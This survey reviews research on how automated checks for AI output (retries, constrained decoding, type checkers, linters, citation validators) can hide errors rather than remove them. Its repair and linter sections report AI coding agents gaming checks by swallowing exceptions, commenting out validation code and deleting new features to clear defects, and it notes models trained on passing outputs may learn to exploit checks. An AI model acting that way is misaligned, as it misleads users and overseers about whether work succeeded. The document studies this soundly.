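The term in square brackets is the probability that at least one attempt passes, and it approaches 1 as *N* grows. The fraction in front is the precision of the accepted output, which does not depend on *N*. The probability of success is the same whether the first accepted output is used or a random one. With *a* = 0.70 and *w* = 0.10, success is 70% after one attempt, 84% after two and 86.8% after three, so the first two retries provide almost all of the possible gain.

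When tasks differ in difficulty, the overall ceiling is the average of the formula's results for each task. In the example, the ceiling is 99.0% for the easy tasks and 70.3% for the hard ones, or 84.6% overall. A developer who measured precision only on first attempts would get 87.5% and expect too much from retrying. The measurement also doesn't carry over to a new model, because stronger models' wrong answers tend to pass the same tests more often.

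To raise the ceiling, a developer has to make the check more discriminating. Running it several times may not be enough, because the verdicts can share mistakes. Iyengar tested this with eight LLM judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On MATH-500, a third of all wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Replacing a single verdict with the majority of nine verdicts left the average ceiling unchanged at 72%, because the majority accepted slightly more of both the correct and the wrong answers. On GPQA, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and the majority vote raised the average ceiling from 57% to 64%.

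### When the check rejects correct outputs

Real checks also reject some correct outputs. Iyengar gives an example from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real problems from software projects. An AI agent wrote one patch for each problem, and an LLM estimated the probability that the patch was right. Without a filter, the agent resolved 32.5% of the problems. When the system withheld patches that the LLM rated below 50%, the figure fell to 25.1%. The filter had removed almost a quarter of the correct patches, and the agent had no second attempt to replace them.

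This comparison counts both missing and wrong patches as failures. A team that is harmed much more by a wrong patch than by a missing one might still want the filter. The best setting also depended on the number of attempts. Iyengar's method for choosing the setting used no filter with one attempt, a lenient filter with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

False rejections lower the highest accuracy that retrying can reach. Stroebl and colleagues consider them the lesser problem because a system can generate more samples until a correct one passes, and they are right about the chance of ending up with some accepted output. But if the check in the first example rejects one in five correct outputs as well as all the visible errors, the ratio of correct outputs to silent errors falls from 70:10 to 56:10. Unlimited retries then leave 15.2 silent errors per 100 requests instead of 12.5,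 because some requests that already had a correct answer are retried and end with a silent error.

In the worst case, a check accepts correct and wrong outputs equally often. Bae found nearly this result with ArmorRM, a model trained to score answers, on 414 GPQA questions that Llama 3.1 8B seldom answered correctly. With the threshold set to accept 5% of the wrong answers, ArmorRM accepted only about 5% of the correct ones. After an average of two attempts per question, 1.0% of the questions had an accepted correct answer and 7.8% had an accepted wrong one. A perfect check would have accepted correct answers to 23.3% of the questions.

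### Repairs that remove the signal and keep the fault

A system that retries throws the rejected output away and generates a new one, while one that repairs gives the agent the error message and has it change the output until the check passes. Repair is often better because the message may point to the exact line that is wrong, so the agent can leave the rest alone. But the agent can also satisfy the check by removing whatever triggered the message.

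Suppose that the invoice program adds up delivery charges and crashes because one supplier writes 12.50 with a comma, as "12,50". The agent could convert the comma to a point. It could also write this:

```
try:
    total += float(row["delivery"])
except ValueError:
    total += 0
```

In Python, a program that cannot carry out an instruction raises an exception, which stops the program unless other code catches it. The code above catches the exception and adds zero. Programmers call this swallowing an exception, and here it turns a visible error into a silent one. The program now runs to the end and passes a test for crashes, but it still hasn't read the amount that caused the exception, so the total is 12.50 too low.

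In the *c*, *v*, *s* model, whether repair is better than retrying depends on how often the agent hides the fault instead of fixing it. With easy and hard tasks, retrying turned 5.4 of the 20 visible errors into silent ones, or 27%. Repair leaves fewer silent errors than retrying if the agent hides the fault in less than 27% of cases and fixes it in the rest. If the agent hid the fault in half the cases, repair would leave 20 silent errors per 100 requests, twice as many as with no check.

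*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of safety failures in AI coding assistants, includes a case in which the hidden fault was in a check. An agent encountered a type mismatch error in validation code. It commented out the code and left a note that someone should finish it later. This removed the error message but also stopped the validation from running.

*AIRA* (Parris, 2026) looked for such patterns on a larger scale. A program scanned 955 files attributed to AI tools and 955 written by people for code that hides failures, such as a function that reports "ok" whether or not it saved the data. It found 0.435 serious cases per file in the AI group and 0.242 in the human group, and the AI rate was higher in all three programming languages.

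The scan only matched patterns in the text of the code, so it did not establish that anything had gone wrong. Some of the flagged code may be deliberate. For instance, a weather widget can reasonably show an old forecast when the connection fails. The two groups of files also came from different projects. And because the scan covered finished files, it does not show how many of the patterns arose when an agent tried to get past a failed check.

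Training a model on the same check can also favour silent errors. Developers often reward a model for outputs that pass, or train it on those outputs, so a silent error counts as much as a correct answer and a visible error counts for nothing. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained this way may learn to exploit the check's weaknesses. Parris suggests that human raters have a similar effect if they mark down a crash more than a wrong result, but the scan did not test this. Rao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer answers that passed over answers that failed. Drawing 16 answers per problem instead of 2 gave them three times as many training pairs, but the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks was slightly lower, at 20.7 instead of 21.7. They attribute this partly to lucky guesses among the passing answers and partly to training on answers that the model would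 rarely have produced.

### Showing the failure instead

A system can also stop trying and report the failure. *LACUNA* (2026) describes a programming system in which a program can call an LLM to write a piece of code. A compiler checks the code, and if it finds an error, the system adds the compiler's messages to the request and tries again. After a fixed number of attempts, the system raises an exception containing the last messages and leaves the calling program to deal with the failure. That program may still catch the exception and ignore it, and a handler meant for one call can accidentally catch the failure of another call nested inside it.

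*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* compares several ways of reporting a failure to an agent. In the main experiment, the agent had to find out how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. The researchers built faults into the catalogue service that made it return a success code with a wrong number, and repeat that number if the agent asked again.

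The check used a rule that any correct count must satisfy. Suppose a catalogue contains 120 liver samples, 50 from women. The counts for liver samples from women and for all other liver samples must add up to 120. If the service ignores the condition about sex, it returns 120 for both groups, and the sum is 240. The surrounding software made the extra requests needed for this comparison, so the check could expose an error that nobody could have seen in the original response.

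Allowing models to answer "cannot be determined" reduced wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%, and withholding the suspect number left 1.7%. Among the seven open models tested, the rate of wrong answers with this permission ranged from 0% to 59%. No model exceeded 4% when the number was withheld and the software accepted only counts that had passed the check.

Allowing agents to give no number had almost no effect without the check's evidence, and 73.3% of answers were still wrong. Among newer commercial models given both a warning and permission, GPT-5.6 Sol answered wrongly 2.3% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 45.1%. Withholding reduced both rates to 1.4% or less. Even when an error is visible to an agent, the agent may still give the user the wrong number without a caveat unless the surrounding software prevents it.

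Withholding answers also removed some correct ones. Correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4% on the faulty tasks, while accuracy stayed at 84.9% on tasks without a fault. The overall effect therefore depends on how common faults are. If a quarter of the tasks were faulty, the researchers' figures imply about 22 wrong and 68 correct answers per 100 tasks without the check, and about 2 wrong and 65 correct with it. In the model's terms, the check turns about 20 silent errors into visible ones and loses three correct answers.

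The check did less well on six kinds of fault that the researchers devised after finishing its design. In tests of the software without an agent, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, because some faults produced wrong counts that still added up. The researchers used the same faults to test automatic repair, in which the software recalculates a suspect count by another route. Across 216 tasks, repair gave 79 correct answers and 102 wrong ones, while withholding gave 41 correct and 53 wrong. The 49 additional wrong answers were repairs that the software had marked as verified.

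Showing a failure early can also lead to more correct answers. In another experiment, agents queried nine real research databases using documentation in which one filter had the wrong name. Without checks, they gave a correct count 3.5% of the time. Sending every request twice didn't help, because the databases ignored the misnamed filter both times. With the checks, 69.5% of the counts were correct. Most of the gain came from a comparison with each database's published list of parameters, which rejected the wrong name before the request went out, while the agent could still look for the right one.

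## Schema checks, linters and type checkers

The company in the invoice example ran its schema check, linter and type checker on finished records and programs. Developers can also apply a schema or type rules while the model is writing, so that it cannot produce invalid output. Researchers can switch this method, called constrained decoding, on and off, so they have been able to compare a model's errors on the same tasks with and without a check.

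### How constrained decoding works

An LLM writes one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs the model picks one. Constrained decoding changes the procedure as follows:

1. Before the model starts, the software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determines which strings of characters are valid records.
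2. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token.
3. The software finds the tokens after which no valid record would be possible and sets their probabilities to zero. Engineers call this masking.
4. The software rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, picks a token and adds it to the record.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the record is complete. The model cannot stop earlier.

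Suppose an invoice record so far reads `{"amount":` and the schema requires a number. The mask removes letters and quotation marks and leaves the digits. The model can still write either 1280 or 1820.

Masking can even produce a wrong value. Suppose the model is about to write the amount as text, "1,280", which an ordinary schema check would reject. The mask blocks the opening quotation mark, so the model starts with the digit 1 and then adds the comma. In JSON, a comma after a number ends the value, and the grammar allows it as long as another field follows. The resulting record is valid but gives the amount as 1. Unlike a retry, masking keeps what the model has already written and tests only whether some valid ending exists.

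### Valid records with wrong values

In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) measured how often valid records contain wrong values. They gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared the answers with reference records that people had written and an LLM had cross-checked. The texts were 5,000 sets of Wikipedia paragraphs, 209 scanned or printed documents and 115 recordings of meetings. The models received the documents and meetings as text, so the results exclude errors in reading images or recognising speech.

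The main measure, value accuracy, is the share of values in the reference record that the model reproduces exactly and in the same position. An output that fails the schema check scores zero. In one example, the reference record lists a film director's name as "Hal Ashby", his nationality as "American" and whether he is alive as "false". A model that gives his nationality as "United States" but matches the other two values scores 67%, and its record passes the schema check.

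| Source | Best value accuracy | Schema pass rate of the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 83.0% (GLM-4.7) | 97.2% |
| Documents (images) | 67.2% (Gemma-4-31B) | 99.5% |
| Meetings (audio) | 23.7% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 86.0% |

Schema compliance was near-perfect only on the Wikipedia texts, where the median model passed 97.5% of the time. On the meetings, pass rates ranged from 54% to 99%.

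Value accuracy overstates the errors, because few people would call "United States" a mistake in the example above. Exact matching also penalised "First of December" for "December 1st", an ISBN without the prefix "ISBN:", and correct lists in a different order. Other mismatches were real errors. For example, one model gave a product's target age as 25 to 35 instead of the 15 to 35 stated in the meeting. Singh and colleagues do not count each kind of mismatch, so the 17% that GLM-4.7 missed on text is an upper estimate of its error rate, and nearly three of those 17 points come from invalid outputs. On the meetings, a looser measure based on shared words gives Gemini 2.5 Flash 46% instead of 24%. JigsawStack, the company behind the benchmark, has its own model in the ranking.

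Across three OpenAI models in the study, schema failures nearly disappeared but wrong values remained. On text, GPT-4.1 failed the schema check 2.6% of the time, GPT-5 1.2% and GPT-5.4 0.1%. Their value accuracy was 81.1%, 79.5% and 82.5%, respectively. An invalid output scores zero, so the fall in schema failures alone could explain the small gain from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4. However, the researchers turned reasoning off or down to the minimum for all three, and stronger models have appeared since.

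When the model providers also enforced the schema for the meetings, Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of valid outputs rose from 86.0% to 95.6%, and its value accuracy rose from 23.7% to 27.0%. Of the 9.6 points of additional valid output, about 3 matched the reference and 6 did not. Gemini 3 Flash Preview gained the same 9.6 points of valid output and 2.2 points of value accuracy. By this strict measure, enforcement gave the Gemini models more correct values but also more wrong or missing values in valid records. With GPT-5.4, valid output and value accuracy both fell slightly.

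### The same models with and without a mask

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) is the closest thing to a controlled test. Chavan ran five small open models on 14 tasks, such as copying the fields of a receipt or choosing which functions to call. Each model did every task without a constraint and with two constrained decoding tools, Outlines and XGrammar. The software always picked the most probable allowed token, so random sampling did not cause any of the differences.

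| Model | Valid outputs, no constraint | Valid outputs, either tool | Content accuracy, no constraint | Content accuracy, XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.771 | 0.986 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.777 | 0.991 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 92.9% | 100% | 0.871 | 0.943 |
| Phi-4-mini | 92.9% | 100% | 0.929 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With 14 tasks per model, these percentages amount to eight invalid outputs, three from each Llama model and one each from Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-4-mini. XGrammar also raised content accuracy by a total of about eight tasks, so by Chavan's scoring the constraint turned almost every visible failure into a correct output. This counts against the strong thesis that such checks only hide errors, although eight outputs is a small sample.

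The receipt task shows why it worked. Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-4-mini had read the prices correctly and made a mistake only in the format, writing them as text ("4.98" or "$4.98") where the schema required a number. Once the mask blocked the quotation mark, both models wrote the right number.

Another task required two function calls, one to search the web and one to send an email. The schema required at least one call, and Qwen3-0.6B made only the search, with or without a constraint. With XGrammar, Llama-3.2-1B made both calls and filled in every required field, which earned full marks, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The score checked only whether the fields were present. The program that sent the email would not detect the problem, though a recipient would notice it immediately.

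### When a forced format lowers accuracy

A constraint may also make the answers themselves worse. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models with at most 1.7 billion parameters on 1,000 short problems each, in arithmetic, logic and similar subjects. In one condition the prompt asked for an answer in JSON, and in another the software enforced a schema that allowed only the answer.

| Per 100 problems | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
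|---|---|---|
| Valid and correct | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Invalid | 38.5 | 0.0 |
| Valid and wrong | 49.5 | 88.9 |

The total number of errors hardly changed, but almost all the visible ones became silent. Discarding the invalid answers would have produced one more correct answer and 39 fewer wrong ones per 100 problems than enforcement did. About 20% of accepted answers were correct without enforcement, compared with 11% with it.

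The first row also understates how often the models found the right answer. When Ray counted correct answers in malformed JSON too, accuracy was 19.7% without enforcement and 11.0% with it. In arithmetic, it was 32.2% without enforcement and 5.3% with it. Ray's explanation is that a small model needs to write out intermediate steps, and the schema leaves no room for them. A smaller experiment with four models supports this. When the models solved the problem freely and put the answer into the schema afterwards, 40.7% of answers were correct, all of them valid, compared with 26.8% when the schema applied from the start.

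One of the three models, SmolLM2-1.7B, gained accuracy under the schema rather than losing it, because it had so often failed to write valid JSON on its own.

In Ray's second experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 requests into calendar entries. All the entries were valid whether or not the software enforced the schema, but the share with the right details fell from 91.5% without enforcement to 48.0% with it. Of the 104 faulty entries, 102 were wrong only in the duration. One request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid entry for 180 minutes.

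An ideal mask would have changed nothing here, because it blocks only tokens that break the schema, and the model's unconstrained answers never broke it. So either the software imposed something beyond the schema, such as a fixed order of fields or fixed spacing, or the two conditions differed in some other way. Ray does not identify the cause, but found in the first experiment that SmolLM2's accuracy depended on which software ran the model. The calendar result is therefore better evidence about a particular implementation than about schemas in general.

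*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) found mixed results for larger models. Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, extracted data from 35 PDF documents. Their outputs were valid 51% of the time when the schema was in the prompt, but only 37% of the time with the providers' own structured output modes. Most of the drop came from résumés, where every provider rejected the schema outright. A rejected schema produces an error message, so in this case the stricter check made failures more visible. For financial reports, which had a schema of 369 fields, no model produced a valid output in either mode.

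Where the providers accepted the schema, accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others. GPT-5.2 went from 6.2% to 51.0% of fields correct on research papers, while GPT-5 fell from 86.9% to 70.0% on credit agreements. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that following the format may take attention away from the document. But invalid outputs score zero, so two invalid outputs among the ten agreements would cause the same 22-field drop.

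The study also found a gap between form and content in tables of sports results, where 90% of the outputs were valid but only 12.5% of the fields passed. As with "United States", the scoring exaggerates the gap. The benchmark scores a whole list of athletes as one field, which can fail because its structure differs even if most of the names and times are right.

### Type checkers

Type rules can constrain a program as a model writes it, much as a schema constrains a record. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type checking. About 94% of the compilation errors in the models' programs were type errors, and 6% were syntax errors.

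In one example, the variable `num` holds a number and the model has just written `parseInt(num`, but `parseInt` requires text. An ordinary type checker examines complete programs, while this system checks whether an unfinished one can still become valid. It searches for operations that would turn a number into text and finds `.toString()`, so it lets the model continue that way and blocks a closing bracket. To save time, it tests only the token the model picks and has the model pick again if that token is invalid. With the smallest model, the first pick was valid 99.4% of the time.

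The researchers tested six open models on the HumanEval exercises and a similar set, MBPP. When the models wrote programs from a description, the constraint reduced compilation errors by an average of 75.3% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP. The share of programs that passed the exercises' unit tests rose by only about two percentage points on each set. Gemma 2 2B's share on HumanEval rose from 29.1% to 30.2%.

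Part of the reason is that most programs compiled anyway. But the published tables also make it possible to work out what became of the programs that the constraint rescued, because the researchers replaced only programs that had failed to compile:

| Model | Compilation errors removed | Now pass the tests | Now compile but fail the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 99 | about 15 | about 84 |
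| CodeLlama 34B | 97 | about 28 | about 69 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 26 | 17 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 21 | 15 | 6 |
| All six models | 329 | about 114 | about 215 |

About a third of the rescued programs worked, and the rest compiled but did the wrong thing. The constraint therefore reduced the total number of faulty programs but increased the number with faults the compiler could not detect. Some of the 215 may crash when a user runs them, so they are not necessarily all silent errors. The stronger models produced fewer compilation errors without the constraint, and most of their rescued programs worked. A type constraint therefore changes fewer of a strong model's programs, but a larger share of those changes are real improvements.

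### Linters and other rule checkers

Linter feedback can greatly reduce linter warnings. Blyth, Licorish and Treude (2025), in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, passed warnings from the Python tools Pylint and Bandit back to GPT-4o for up to ten rounds. Security issues fell from more than 40% to 13%, and readability violations from more than 80% to 11%. These figures come from the same tools that supplied the feedback, so they do not measure whether the programs worked any better.

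A model can score well on code quality and poorly on correctness, or the reverse. *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026) compared open models and found that Stable-Code-Instruct-3B scored best for code structure but solved the fewest tasks. Simple code is easy to keep tidy, even when it does not do what the task requires. Qwen's code ran correctly more often than most other models' code but broke more lint rules.

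*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) measured whether a rule violation had disappeared and whether the program still compiled and kept its feature. Wynter planted 31 defects in 25 proposed changes to open-source projects. Many broke project rules that were not evident from the code, such as a ban on printing to the console in certain files. Nine free tools, including standard linters and compilers, detected only eight of the defects. Three Claude models then tried to repair the changes, five times each, either by reviewing the code alone or with a commercial checker that reported where each violation was and what a repair should achieve.

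| Model | Working repairs, alone | Working repairs, with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% |

This is strong evidence that feedback from a rule checker can produce real repairs, not just fewer warnings. However, the checker used much more information than an ordinary linter does, and Wynter's company sells it.

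The agents also sometimes removed a defect by deleting part of the new feature, which left the program worse off. Fable 5.1 did this in 44 of 125 runs without the checker, usually by deleting a file that the change had added. Counting only the remaining defects would have put its success rate at 80% instead of 45%. The commercial checker tests for deleted files, and with it Fable never removed a feature. When Wynter turned that test off, Fable did so in 17 runs, and Sonnet's count rose from two to 29. Sonnet had done so in 31 runs without any checker, so the feedback did not cause the deletions but failed to prevent them when the checker could not detect them.

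A small study of cryptographic software found less benefit. In *Can Coding Agents Migrate to Post-Quantum Cryptography?*, Alquwayfili (2025) asked agents to change a program's method of signing files, with or without access to a checker that reported build failures and failed tests. For Qwen3-Coder, access raised the number of programs that compiled from 13 to 17 out of 20, but none met all the requirements with or without it. For Qwen3.8, the number that compiled rose from 18 to 20, and the number that met all the requirements stayed at 18. The agents could choose whether to use the checker, and the study could have missed a modest benefit with only 20 attempts per condition. Single trials with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded both with and without the checker.

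### Specifications that run but are wrong

A solver is a program that finds answers by exact rules. It takes a formal specification, which is a precise description of a problem in a language the solver can process. If the specification is right, the solver's answer is reliable, so developers use LLMs to translate problems from ordinary language into specifications and then run the solver on them. The solver reports an error if it cannot read or run a specification, but it has no access to the original problem, so it cannot detect when a specification runs but describes the wrong problem.

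In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) counted the failures beyond that point. They examined first attempts by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at logic problems (deciding whether a conclusion follows from some premises), constraint problems (finding a solution that satisfies a list of requirements) and planning problems (finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal).

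| Kind of specification | Failures | Share that ran but were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 1,088 | 88.0% |
| Constraint programming | 220 | 39.1% |
| Planning | 187 | 100% |
| All | 1,495 | 82.3% |

The planning figure needs correcting because 116 of the 187 failures came from a defect in the benchmark. Its problem texts reversed the positions of neighbouring tiles and contained sentences such as "The robot is at tile robot1", which names the robot instead of the tile. The programs that generated the texts and scored the answers gave no error message, so the defect was itself a silent error. The other 71 failures also ran without errors, and excluding the 116 lowers the overall share only to about 81%.

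Sending the solver's error messages back to the model raised accuracy by 10.7 percentage points on constraint problems, where such messages were common. It made no difference in logic and planning, where nearly every wrong specification already ran without producing an error message.

Asking the model to review its own specification, an obvious remedy, can introduce new errors. In the logic problems, self-review flagged every wrong specification but also 90.6% of the correct ones. Across all the problems and four models, the resulting rewrites broke 11.8% of the previously correct specifications. Similarly, when the coding agents in Wynter's study reviewed changes that contained no defect, they usually edited the code anyway, whereas with the checker they left it alone.

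Vaccarino and colleagues replaced self-review with deterministic diagnosis, a set of fixed tests that need neither an LLM nor the right answer. Some tests examine the specification alone, for instance for undeclared names. Others rerun the solver to check whether the premises contradict each other or which requirements conflict. A third group compares the specification with the problem text, for example by checking that the specification declares five blocks when the problem has five. An LLM then repairs the fault, and the system keeps the new version only if the tests find less wrong with it than before.

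This procedure broke 1.3% of the correct specifications and raised average accuracy by 12.9 percentage points over first attempts, compared with about 4 points for self-review. In the logic problems, the diagnosis wrongly flagged a fault in 42.6% of the correct specifications. Most of the protection for correct specifications came from the rule for accepting repairs, which rejected 94.6% of the rewrites that would have turned a right answer into a wrong one. The tests remain weakest at catching omissions, because a specification that leaves out one of the problem's requirements can run without triggering a solver error.

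## Citation validators

In the invoice example, the citation validator tested only whether each source existed, so it flagged a broken link but passed a real tax rule that did not cover the company's purchases. A validator can check more than whether a source exists, but the additional checks take more work.

### From existence to support

| Question | How a checker answers it | Example of a failure |
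|---|---|---|
| Does the reference exist? | Search a registry for the title or number | A court case that an LLM invented |
| Does the link open? | Request the page and read the status code | A page that has gone offline |
| Is the source on the topic? | Compare the subject of the source with the claim | A claim about vaccines cites a study of eyes |
| Does the source support the claim? | Read the source and compare the details | The source gives a different figure |
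| Does the cited page support the claim? | Find the page and read it closely | The right case, but the wrong page |

A validator can answer the first two questions with little compute. The other three require a person or an LLM to read the source, except that if the citation includes a quotation, a program can search the source for those exact words.

A reference can exist even if its link is dead. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, looked up dead links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted a link as invented if the archive had no copy. Across ten systems that answer questions with web links, 5% to 18% of the links did not open and 3% to 13% seemed never to have existed. For OpenAI's deep research agent, which searches many pages and writes a long report, about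 two thirds of the dead links had once led to real pages.

Checking whether a cited work exists is also difficult. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) found that five reference checkers misread references, relied on incomplete records and gave inconsistent results. In *GHOSTCITE* (2026), Xu, Qiu and colleagues ran their own checker on 2.2 million citations in published computer science papers. It flagged 2,530, which sixteen assistants spent about a month checking by hand. Only 739 were invalid, while 1,301 were valid references that the checker had failed to match and the rest pointed to websites and other non-academic sources. Because valid references can fail these checks, *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) recommends sending failed references to a person instead of rejecting them automatically.

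Even a citation that passes all five tests can accompany wrong advice. In an example from *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), an LLM confirms that a user has 30 days to appeal and cites the US federal rule on appeal deadlines. The rule exists and is on topic, and the cited paragraph does set a 30-day deadline. But a federal agency is a party to the user's case, and another paragraph sets a 60-day deadline for such cases.

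### Working links and unsupported claims

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, put three of these questions to the same citations. They had 14 models write research reports with web links, using questions from a pool of 130. A program extracted each sentence with its link and tried to open the page. An LLM judge then decided whether the page was on the topic of the sentence and whether it supported the facts in it. Five of the models show the range:

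| Model | Link works | Source on topic | Source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open model) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For all eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of sources were on topic, but only 39% to 77% supported the claim. Of 2,159 links from GPT-5.4, one failed to open. A link checker would have removed that link but left the citations that the judge considered unsupported, which were roughly half of the total.

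In a second experiment, the researchers varied how many tool calls, such as searches and page requests, two models could make. Working links and relevant sources stayed above 92% throughout, while support fell:

| Maximum tool calls | Supported, GPT-5.4 | Supported, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
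| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, in which a model that has read more pages is more likely to mix up which fact came from which page.

There are several reasons to treat the support figures as a lower bound. The judge scored a citation as a failure if the source contradicted the claim, if the source did not mention it, or if its verdict was uncertain. People reviewed only 50 to 100 of its judgements. The program also assigned a link at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence that had no link of its own. Suppose the memo in the invoice example reads: "The company bought desks in March. It can reclaim the tax on them. The standard rate is 20%." A link to the official table of tax rates follows. The writer meant the link to support only the last sentence, but the program tests it against all three, and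 the first two fail.

This rule could also explain part of the fall in the support score with more tool calls. If a model that has searched more writes longer passages between links, more sentences inherit a link that was never meant for them. These sentences would usually still be on topic, so the support score would fall while the relevance score stayed about the same, which matches the results.

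The samples also seem small. The share of questions each model completed is always a multiple of one thirtieth, which fits 30 questions per model rather than 130. In the second experiment, the smallest counts that match GPT-5.4's percentages are 11 of 14 citations supported with two tool calls and 20 of 120 with 150 tool calls, a difference too large to be chance. For Claude Opus 4.6, the smallest counts are 4 of 5 and 11 of 19. The true counts may be higher, but Claude's decline is much less certain than GPT-5.4's.

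### Partly supported claims

A yes-or-no score also doesn't show how much of a claim lacks support. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a finer scale in *Verifiable by Construction*. They gave 14 models a set of 222 medical questions, along with the relevant sections of four clinical guidelines. Each model had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. A program checked whether the quoted words appeared in the cited section, and an LLM judge decided whether they supported the claim fully, partly or not at all. A quotation counted only towards the sentence just before it.

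| Share of claims | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a verified quotation | 56.5% | 98.3% | 98.0% |
| At least partly supported by it | 47.0% | 98.3% | 97.7% |
| Fully supported by it | 24.9% | 75.6% | 37.1% |

The program found that 31% of the quotations from Haiku, the weakest of these models, did not match the source. All of Opus 5's quotations matched, so the check had nothing to remove, yet most of the model's claims went beyond what it had quoted.

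For most of those claims, though, Opus 5 had read the evidence but quoted too little of it. When the researchers searched the sections it had read for better quotations, the share of fully supported claims rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. A doctor still can't verify an answer from quotations that leave out the evidence, but this failure is much less dangerous than a false claim. Some of the failures that Onweller and colleagues counted are probably of this kind too.

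### Real papers that do not support the claim

In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) checked first whether cited papers existed and then whether they supported the claims. Three models answered unsolved biomedical questions using tools such as literature databases. They cited 4,863 identifiers, mostly record numbers from these databases, and only about 35 were fabricated.

Jeong's first attempt had put the number more than ten times higher. The databases had temporarily refused some requests because there were too many, and the program had recorded those papers as missing.

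For the second level, an LLM judge read the title and abstract of each real paper. Jeong calls a citation "wrong-paper" if the paper does not support the claim at all, and repeated the audit with a second judge from another company:

| Model | Real citations | Wrong paper, judged by GLM-5.1 | Wrong paper, judged by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 20.2% | 13.0% |
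| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| All three | 4,649 | 15.9% | 10.6% |

The overall figure mostly reflects DeepSeek-V4, which produced 72% of the citations. Without GLM-5.1 it would be 15.0%, and if each model counted equally it would be 30%. GLM-5.1's rate is based on about 55 wrong papers out of 97. Sampling error alone gives a range of 47% to 66%, which is still far above the other two models' rates.

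The two judges rank the models in the same order, though they disagree about the level. Non-experts who checked a sample flagged fewer citations than the judges did and agreed only weakly with the judges' verdicts, which no medical experts have reviewed. On the other hand, the judges placed nearly half of all citations in a middle category, "partially supports", which the 15.9% excludes.

In one case, a model wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine was about 91% effective and cited an ophthalmology study that never mentions a vaccine. The figure was roughly right, and the model had named the correct trial in its text. A check that only confirms the cited study exists would pass this citation, but anyone who opened the link would see the mistake at once, and a program that compared topics would also detect it.

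GLM-5.1 was also the only one of the three that often invented identifiers. Only 84.7% of its citations existed, compared with more than 99% for the others. In this small group, fabricated references were therefore a reason to distrust the real ones, and a validator that silently deleted them would hide that warning from the reader.

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) offers a possible explanation for such mismatches. According to its summary of work by van Dort and Heuss, when a model answers from retrieved documents, whether it attaches a citation is determined separately from whether its statement came from the cited passage.

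### The right case with the wrong page

Lawyers often cite a particular page of a court decision, because one decision can deal with many separate issues. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested whether LLMs can verify such citations. Verma took real citations from US court opinions and legal briefs and altered some of them by substituting a different case or changing only the page number. Fourteen model configurations then received the citing passage and the cited page, or the whole case if the citation gave no page, and had to decide whether the cited text supported the claim.

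The validators caught 93% to 100% of the substitutions when the new case came from an unrelated document, and 74% to 93% when the same opinion cited the new case elsewhere. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

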